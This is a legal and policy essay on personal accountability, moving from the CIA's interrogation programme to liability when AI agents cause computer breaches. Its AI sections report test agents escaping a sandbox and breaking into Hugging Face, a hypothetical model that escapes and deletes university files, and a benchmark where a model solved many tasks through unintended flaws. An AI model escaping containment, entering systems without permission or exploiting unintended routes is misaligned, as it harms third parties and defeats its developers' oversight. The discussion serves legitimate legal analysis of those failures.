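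The convictions were for kidnapping. Italy joined the convention in 1989 but did not make torture a specific crime until 2017. Its justice ministry never asked the United States to extradite the agents, and Italian presidents later granted pardons or shorter sentences to several of them. None is known to have gone to prison in Italy. Still, the convicted agents could no longer travel safely in Europe. Portuguese police arrested one, Sabrina De Sousa, at Lisbon airport in 2015.

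### Why no CIA officer faced charges

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. He called this "the problem of many hands", and the CIA's programme fits the description. Two contract psychologists devised the techniques, government lawyers approved them, headquarters authorised their use, and medical staff treated prisoners so that interrogators could continue.

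In November 2002 a prisoner died of suspected hypothermia at a site that the Senate committee calls COBALT. Staff had left him partly naked and chained to a concrete floor. The CIA had put a junior officer with no relevant experience in charge of the site, and no unit at headquarters was clearly responsible for interrogations. The agency's leaders later said they had known little or nothing about what happened there.

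Thompson proposed asking whether each official's acts or omissions contributed to the harm, and whether the official acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected the simpler solutions of blaming only the person at the top or the organisation as a whole. Ignorance is a poor excuse for someone who ought to have found out, so the managers who left an untrained officer in charge of COBALT bear some of the blame. A criminal court, however, has to be sure what each manager knew and intended. International criminal law makes it easier to convict superiors by punishing those who consciously disregard clear information about their subordinates' crimes, but US federal criminal law has no general rule of this kind.

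Many of the interrogators could also say that government lawyers had told them the techniques were legal. Holder had a fair point here, since it is unjust for a government to tell its employees an act is lawful and then jail them for it. But if the lawyers are not liable either, officials can escape punishment by finding a lawyer who will approve what they want. The Justice Department's ethics office concluded in 2009 that two lawyers who wrote the 2002 opinions had committed professional misconduct. A senior department official overruled it the next year and found only poor judgment. A better rule would protect people who honestly relied on legal advice and hold accountable those who misled the lawyers or wrote the advice in bad faith.

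But legal advice cannot be the whole explanation. Interrogators used the techniques on at least 17 prisoners without authorisation from headquarters, and doused several with cold water before the Justice Department had approved it. Holder's rule did not protect people who went beyond the guidance. Durham concentrated on such unauthorised methods and still brought no charges.

The CIA controlled much of the evidence Durham would have needed. It had filmed the interrogations of two prisoners but destroyed the tapes in 2005. Durham investigated the destruction too, again without bringing charges. The CIA had also kept almost no detailed records at COBALT in 2002. For the Senate committee's own study, staff had to read the documents in a building leased by the CIA. They could not interview CIA officers, because Durham's investigation put the officers in legal jeopardy and the agency would not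 compel them to appear. His investigation therefore weakened the study that informed the public, even though it led to no charges. Similarly, investigators of the chemical attacks in Syria gained access to government files only after rebels had overthrown the government.

In 2014 the CIA's inspector general criticised five agency staff over a search of computers that Senate investigators were using. An internal board reviewed their conduct, according to the CIA's *Redacted December 2014 Agency Accountability Board Report* (2014). VICE News' *The Google Search That Made the CIA Spy on the US Senate* reported that the board overturned nearly all of the inspector general's findings and cleared the staff. The agency had responded similarly to the death at COBALT, deciding not to discipline one officer because headquarters had at the time been "motivated to extract any and all operational information"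 from the prisoner.

Durham worked for the government whose policy he was examining, though not for the CIA. The Justice Department had approved the techniques and now had to decide whether to prosecute people for using them. A trial would have drawn public attention to its own advice. Milan's prosecutors had no such conflict and went much further, though they depended on a justice ministry that did not want a quarrel with Washington. In 2020 the International Criminal Court authorised an investigation that could have covered CIA prisons in Afghanistan and Europe. The United States imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor, and in 2021 her successor gave priority to crimes by the Taliban and Islamic State.

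State secrecy protected the Italian officials accused of helping the CIA. A lower court had sentenced Nicolò Pollari, the former head of Italy's military intelligence service, to ten years, and his deputy to nine. In February 2014 Italy's highest court acquitted both on grounds of state secrecy, according to ANSA's *Human rights court condemns Italy on CIA snatch* (2016). Two years later the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Italy. It found that Italian courts had established the truth and convicted the culprits, but that the government had then prevented any punishment, according to the International Law Blog's *European Court of Human Rights decision in Nasr and Ghali v Italy* (2016). Much of the supposedly secret information had already appeared in newspapers, and when governments do need to protect agents' identities and methods, a court can often do that by hearing part of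 a case in private.

A new government may also prefer not to reopen the past. Holder endorsed Obama's wish to "look forward and not backward", and said intelligence officers who acted within legal guidance needed protection. Reopening the past was more dangerous in Argentina. In 1985 a court there convicted five leaders of the former military dictatorship, and two years later junior officers mutinied over further trials. Argentina's Congress responded with a law that excused most of them on the ground that they had obeyed orders, and a later president pardoned the convicted leaders. The supreme court struck the law down in 2005. Juan Méndez, a former UN special rapporteur on torture, told the IBA panel that hundreds of people in Argentina and Chile were serving sentences or facing prosecution, some of them 30 years after the crimes. The delay had made the trials safer because the army was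 by then much less of a threat, but many victims and suspects had died.

### Bans that spare past conduct

Torture was already illegal when the CIA began using its interrogation techniques. Many other bans cover conduct that used to be legal, and they punish nobody for that earlier conduct, on the principle that people should be able to know the law before they act. For instance, the European Union's ban on scraping faces from the internet did not punish anyone for databases they had built earlier.

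Some governments go further and compensate those who profited. In 1833 the British Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire and set aside £20 million for the owners, about 40 per cent of the government's annual spending. The law covered roughly 800,000 enslaved people, so the owners received on average

£20 million ÷ 800,000 = £25 for each person

The enslaved people received nothing. The law also made most of them work for their former owners as "apprentices" for up to six more years, although Parliament ended this in 1838.

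Supporters of compensation argued that enslaved people were lawful property, which the state had protected. They also argued that slave owners and their creditors had many allies in Parliament and could have delayed abolition for years if it was going to ruin them. If the money brought abolition forward by one year, it spared 800,000 people a year of slavery, at £25 per person. That is a strong reason to have paid, though nobody can know how long the delay would have been. It does not explain why Parliament gave nothing to the people who had been enslaved. Paying owners may also encourage others to hold out for money before they give up a harmful business.

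The payments left an unusually good record of who had profited, because owners had to submit claims to receive them. Commissioners handled more than 40,000 claims, and historians at University College London have used the files to identify the owners by name. The CIA's interrogators had the opposite incentive, since anyone who came forward risked prosecution and gained nothing.

### Whether prosecutions reduce torture

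Melzer calls holding torturers to account the most effective way of preventing torture. The condition for deterrence, p × L > G, gives some reason for doubt when prosecutions are rare. If two torturers in a hundred serve ten years in prison, the expected sentence is

0.02 × 10 years = 0.2 years

or about ten weeks. An interrogator who expects a promotion for results might accept that risk. Money is an even weaker deterrent if the employer pays. In 2007 the CIA agreed to cover the legal costs and liabilities of the company that its two psychologists had founded, and it later paid more than $1 million under the agreement.

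In *Explaining the Deterrence Effect of Human Rights Prosecutions for Transitional Countries* (2010), Hunjoon Kim and Kathryn Sikkink tested the effect of trials in 100 countries that had gone through a political transition, such as the end of a dictatorship or civil war. They compared the years in which each country prosecuted officials for human-rights abuses with its yearly score for torture, political killings, disappearances and political imprisonment. They also allowed for other influences, such as democracy, wealth and war.

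Countries that held prosecutions had less repression than those that did not, and countries with more years of prosecutions had less still. Trials in neighbouring countries also seemed to reduce repression. Kim and Sikkink compared trials with truth commissions, which investigate abuses but punish nobody, and concluded that prosecutions work partly by making people fear punishment and partly by making clear that such abuses are unacceptable.

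The main objection is that governments choose whether to prosecute. A country with honest courts and an obedient army is more likely to hold trials, and would probably have less torture even without them. Statistical controls help only with differences that researchers can measure, and nobody has a good yearly measure of how far a government controls its secret police. The repression scores also rely on published reports by the US State Department and Amnesty International, which could bias the result in the other direction. If trials encourage victims to speak, a country that prosecutes may appear to have more torture when it has less.

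Other researchers at first reached a different result. *The Justice Balance* (2010), by Tricia Olsen, Leigh Payne and Andrew Reiter, found that trials alone had no clear effect on human rights, while trials combined with amnesties were associated with improvement. All three later joined Geoff Dancy, Sikkink and others to write *Behind Bars and Bargains* (2019), which used a new database and tried to account for governments' choices. It found that prosecutions improved protection against abuses such as torture, and that amnesties improved civil and political rights. This makes it more likely that prosecutions help, but the evidence still comes from comparing countries that differ in many ways. Most of it concerns new democracies, so it may not apply to an old one like the United States.

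The case for amnesty depends on who still has power. Fear of prison may deter an official who is deciding whether to start torturing. But a dictator who has already tortured thousands faces prison only if he loses power, so the same fear gives him a reason to stay and keep his secret police. Jack Snyder and Leslie Vinjamuri argued in *Trials and Errors* (2003) that in such cases a bargain that includes amnesty can do more to end abuses than attempting a trial that the new government is too weak to carry out.

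After apartheid, South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission could grant amnesty for political crimes, including torture, only to applicants who fully disclosed what they had done. About 7,100 people applied and 849 received it. Many families learned from the hearings how their relatives had died. But the state prosecuted very few of the people who had been refused amnesty or had never applied, so staying silent turned out to be fairly safe.

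Holder's 2009 promise amounted to a partial amnesty, and the United States got much less for it. The CIA had last used its interrogation techniques in November 2007, so he did not need to offer immunity to end the practice. He could have made the promise conditional on full testimony to Durham or the Senate committee, but he gave it to everyone who had followed the legal guidance and asked for nothing in return.

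## Personal liability when an AI system causes the breach

A court could have tried the CIA's interrogators, but no human carried out the attack when OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face. Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, notes that a person who knowingly did the same thing would have committed a crime. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports would produce something like an indictment with a confession attached (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

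Replacing an employee with an AI agent also affects the company's criminal liability. US federal law generally treats a company as guilty of a crime that an employee commits on the job and partly for the company's benefit. An AI agent cannot be guilty of a crime, so prosecutors would need to show that a person at OpenAI had committed the offence.

### What the hacking law requires

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes people only if they had a particular state of mind. Suppose a manager at Halden, the hypothetical developer, approves a hacking test of its model H-4 with the safeguards off, relying on a sandbox to contain the model. H-4 escapes, breaks into a university's computers and deletes research files.

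One offence is to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. The manager is probably innocent of this, because she intended H-4 to attack the practice targets in the sandbox, not the university. A second offence is to knowingly transmit code and thereby intentionally cause damage. She knowingly started the test, but she did not intend H-4 to delete anyone's research.

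Justice Department policy also requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. If the manager was asleep when H-4 reached the university, she knew none of those facts. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, thinks this excuse works only for the first company whose agents escape, because everyone else now knows what the agents can do. OpenAI may have had an earlier warning. Independent researchers have linked its agents to a May attack on RubyGems, a software package registry, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). OpenAI says it is investigating.

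Kajunju's argument goes a little too far, because knowing that a model can escape is different from knowing that it is escaping now. The case would be much stronger if the manager saw an alert, understood that H-4 was inside the university's network and let it continue.

Recklessness fits her conduct best. People are usually reckless if they know of a substantial risk and take it without a good reason. In *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, the blogger seldo points to a May paper, co-written by OpenAI researchers, about the hacking benchmark involved in the July incident. GPT-5.5 had solved 210 of the benchmark's tasks, but 90 of those through a flaw other than the assigned one. So OpenAI's researchers had reason to expect its models to look for unplanned routes, though attacking a practice target in an unexpected way still falls short of leaving the sandbox.

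In *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish argue that a company could be liable under the CFAA's recklessness clause if it switched off a model's safeguards and left it with some internet access. But that clause applies to a person who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and then "recklessly causes damage", so recklessness about the damage is not enough unless the unauthorised access was intentional.

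The precedents have the same limitation, because each involves a deliberate act. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asks how the attack differs from the Morris worm, a program that spread out of control after Robert Morris, a graduate student, released it in 1988. A court convicted Morris and gave him three years' probation. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, and only the damage was an accident, whereas OpenAI meant its agents to stay in the sandbox. Cohen and colleagues also cite a civil case in which a Porsche software update damaged a car, but Porsche had sent the update on purpose.

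Prosecutors could try to argue that a person who starts an agent accesses whatever the agent later enters. A federal appeals court gave that argument a little support in August 2026. It held that when a customer sends Perplexity's shopping agent to Amazon's website, the customer, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). In an internal test, the developer is in the customer's position. But Perplexity's customers had asked the agent to go to Amazon, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have asked an agent to go to Hugging Face.

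### Whether anyone will face charges

Most of the lawyers who have commented publicly expect no prosecution. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under the present law. Kiran Raj, another former department official, called it a "pretty big stretch" to say the companies had intended the hacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?*

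Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, also doubts that a criminal case would succeed. He said a defendant would have to be at least reckless, meaning "substantially certain the crime would occur", according to The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* That is closer to the usual definition of knowledge than of recklessness. Ordinary recklessness would be easier to prove, but prosecutors would still have to show intentional access.

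Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, is more open to a case. He told the Los Angeles Times that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its AI agents recklessly, and would have to decide whether to make an example of such a company.

The government has not sounded eager to prosecute. In June, President Trump ordered the attorney general to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers. But in September the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who created rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". He added that it could not punish people who lawfully built something that a criminal then altered. No criminal had altered OpenAI's models, so Patel's remarks left the question of reckless testing open. By early December, no prosecutor was publicly known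 to have charged anyone over the hacks.

Civil cases are easier, because a plaintiff can win by showing that the developer was careless. Calo thinks it should now be fairly simple to prove that a developer could have foreseen an escape. Hugging Face's chief executive said in July that the company would not sue for the time being. But Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, has sued OpenAI under California's hacking law and the Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI is contesting the suit, and points out that it published a technical report, slowed its development and held back a model that did not meet its standards. If the non-profit wins, the company will pay, but its managers may not lose anything personally.

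### Proposals to change the law

On 1 October Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes two main changes to the law:

- An operator who knowingly runs an AI agent would be liable under the CFAA if the agent recklessly causes hacking damage.
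- A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place.

The second change would remove the main obstacle to prosecuting Halden. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the manager intended H-4 to enter the university, because Halden knew about H-4's hacking ability and was testing it. The trial would be about whether the sandbox was a reasonable safeguard.

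The bill goes further than most criminal laws, because "had reason to know" is a standard of carelessness, and legislatures seldom imprison people for carelessness unless somebody dies. Its duties fall on operators and developers, which are usually companies. Murphy said the bill would make the heads of big AI companies "develop responsibly or face prison time", but prosecutors would still have to connect a chief executive to the missing safeguard, which is again the problem of many hands.

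Congress had not passed the bill by 9 November, according to Dickinson Wright. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. Other proposals leave individuals out or go much further. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government shut down dangerous models and fine developers up to $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed 20 years in prison for anyone who develops superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. A court could apply that penalty only if the law defined superintelligence precisely.

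### Florida's case against Sam Altman

Florida is already trying to hold an AI executive personally liable. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued five OpenAI entities and their chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. The suit concerns harm to ChatGPT users and to people they harmed. It does not accuse Altman of breaking a safety pledge.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) relies partly on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. Under such laws, an officer is generally liable for deception he took part in, but not merely because of his title. The state therefore alleges that Altman:

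- personally directed ChatGPT's design, safety policies and release;
- chose which features went into production;
- created, directed or approved the deceptive conduct, and profited from it;
- promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", although the state considers ChatGPT unreliable.

The last allegation is the easiest to prove because Altman's statement is public, but he could call it ordinary sales talk. The claim about features could be much more damaging, but the state would need internal records to support it. The state also alleges that OpenAI squeezed the safety evaluation of an earlier model, GPT-4o, into one week to beat a Google launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. If Altman set that deadline knowing what the testers would have to skip, it would be hard to describe him as a figurehead.

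The suit has ten counts, which include negligence, defective design, fraud and public nuisance. Florida wants up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. A New Mexico jury recently found 75,000 violations in a case against Meta, and the same number in Florida would cost

75,000 × $10,000 = $750 million

Altman's first defence is that he lives in California and a Florida court has no power over him personally. His lawyers have expressly reserved that argument, so he may ask the court to dismiss him from the case without disputing what he did.

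OpenAI moved the case to federal court in July, arguing that one count depended on a federal children's privacy law. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that a federal judge sent it back in September. Two weeks later, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary order barring OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. This motion does cite the Hugging Face attack, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models and was willing to work with Florida and other states on rules for the whole industry. No ruling on the motion was publicly known by early December.

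Uthmeier has also opened a criminal inquiry into ChatGPT's alleged role in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*. Victims' families and survivors have sued over the shooting, and OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss their suits.

### Naming a responsible person in advance

Years later, Florida has to reconstruct what Altman decided. Legislators in other fields have avoided some of this work by deciding in advance who will answer for a failure. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires executives to certify their companies' financial reports. Britain's Senior Managers Regime, in force for banks since 2016, requires each bank to record which manager is responsible for what. The American responsible-corporate-officer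 doctrine, which the Supreme Court confirmed in *United States v. Park* (1975), applies mainly to food and medicines.

| Design | Who answers | Trigger | Defence | Heaviest penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | The chief executive and the chief financial officer | Certifying a financial report while knowing that it breaks the rules | An honest belief that the report was sound | 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine |
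| Senior Managers Regime | The manager in charge of the area concerned | The bank breaks a rule in that area, and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it | Reasonable steps, which the regulator has to disprove | An unlimited fine and a ban from the industry, or seven years in prison for a reckless decision that makes a bank fail |
| Park doctrine | Any officer with the authority to prevent or correct the violation | The company breaks the law and the officer did not prevent or correct it, even if the officer knew nothing | The officer was powerless to prevent it | One year in prison for a first offence |

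Sarbanes-Oxley has the longest prison term, but prosecutors have rarely used it. The first chief executive to face trial for a false certificate was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. All five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, and several testified against him. He said they had deceived him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him on all 36 counts. Shareholders later brought a civil suit on HealthSouth's behalf, and a judge ordered him to pay the company $2.9 billion. Another section of the act lets regulators recover executives' bonuses after misconduct at the company, even if the executives did nothing wrong. In 2011 the former head of CSK Auto returned $2.8 million on that basis.

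British regulators have fined only a few people under the Senior Managers Regime, and no one is known to have been prosecuted for causing a bank's failure. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. The case of Carlos Abarca, the technology chief of TSB, is more relevant to AI. TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many could not use their accounts. In 2023 a regulator fined Abarca £81,620 for not doing enough to check that a supplier was ready. The bank's own fine was £48.65 million, about 600 times as much.

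John Park ran Acme Markets, a grocery chain with 36,000 employees, when inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse. He said he had delegated hygiene to people he trusted. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to fix the problem and already knew of a similar one in Philadelphia. He was fined $250. Later penalties were heavier. In 2007, three executives of Purdue, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, agreed to pay $34.5 million. In 2011, four managers at Synthes, a medical-device company, received between five and nine months in prison over illegal trials of a bone cement. In 2015, two egg producers received three months each after a salmonella outbreak that made thousands of people ill. Such cases remain rare, but people have gone to prison without proof that they knew of the violation.

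### What an AI executive would sign

An executive could not honestly certify that a model is safe, because nobody has a reliable test for that. A useful certificate would be limited to facts that the signer can find out. Every three months, Halden's chief executive could sign these statements and send them to a regulator:

1. The attached list contains every known occasion on which a model left its test environment or entered a system without permission.
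2. Every safeguard that our framework requires for H-4 was working throughout the quarter, except for the gaps listed.
3. The list of tests with reduced safeguards is complete, and names the manager who approved each one and the containment that manager relied on.
4. I have told our auditor and the board about every serious weakness I know of in our monitoring.

The first statement would have been useful in California's dispute with OpenAI, which allegedly disclosed only 27 of more than 80 losses of control. If an executive had certified a list of 27 as complete while knowing about the others, prosecutors could have charged that person over the false statement without having to settle whether anyone can intend what an agent does.

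The third statement would add little work for a careful company. Cohen and colleagues already advise companies to record each decision to reduce safeguards, the risk assessment behind it and who approved it, because such a record can be a defence against a charge of recklessness.

A certificate alone would not have prevented the July attack, though, since an executive can truthfully report a badly run test. The British model would add a duty to run the test well. Halden would name a head of testing. She would be liable if H-4 escaped and she had not taken reasonable steps, such as trying to break the sandbox first, having someone on duty and installing an automatic stop. A regulator could judge her steps in much the same way as it judged Abarca's supervision of his supplier.

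The Park doctrine suits AI testing less well. OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in third-party software, but its chief executive could hardly claim he was powerless to prevent the escape, because he could have cancelled the test or cut the connection entirely. The defence of powerlessness would therefore almost never work. Executives could avoid the risk of liability only by not testing dangerous models, and somebody has to test them. The doctrine is fairer where the remedy is well known, as it is for rats in a warehouse. An AI law could use it for simple duties such as reporting an incident on time.

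### Scapegoats, silence and insurance

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled, protecting the company and its technology as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one and disabled the vehicle's built-in emergency braking. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking at her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

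Vasquez was at fault, but she had not designed the system or decided to leave one person alone with it. A law that punished whoever approved a test could similarly punish a junior engineer at Halden who clicked "approve" because a deadline left no alternative. The person named as liable should have the authority to stop the test, refuse the deadline and spend money on a better sandbox. Britain's regime handles this well because regulators approve senior managers and know what each one controls. Sarbanes-Oxley is weaker because executives often make subordinates sign their own certificates, and Scrushy defended himself by saying his subordinates had lied to him.

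Fear of prosecution may also make companies less candid. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that at the Senate hearing, Chris Painter, the president of METR, asked companies and the government to share more about incidents, while Hawley pressed for liability. These aims can conflict, because if every escape is a crime, an engineer who reports one may be accusing her boss. Anthropic searched its old test records and found three break-ins, two of which the victims had not noticed. It might not have searched if every escape were a crime.

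This objection is strong against a Park rule for escapes, under which every report would be evidence of an offence. It is much weaker against a certificate, because the offence is hiding an escape, and an executive who lists every one has complied. In American aviation, pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a fine or suspension, though crimes and accidents are excluded. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. As a compromise, AI engineers could have similar protection, but managers who suppress their reports would have none.

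Finally, someone else may pay the executive's fine. If an executive will earn a $5 million bonus from a release and has a 10 per cent chance of being caught, only a loss above $50 million will deter her, by the condition p × L > G. If her company or its insurer pays 90 per cent of the fine, the fine has to exceed $500 million to deter her. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, lets a company reimburse even an officer's criminal fine if the officer acted in good faith and had no reasonable cause to think the conduct unlawful.

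Legislators can close much of this gap. Insurance can't transfer a prison sentence or an industry ban to someone else. Since 2023, American stock-exchange rules have barred listed companies from reimbursing executives for bonuses they must return after an accounting error. Britain's financial regulator bars firms from paying an employee's fine or insuring against it. An employer could still raise salaries to cover the risk, but it would have to pay honest managers more too. The British rule allows insurance for legal costs, which is reasonable because managers who did nothing wrong also need to defend themselves.
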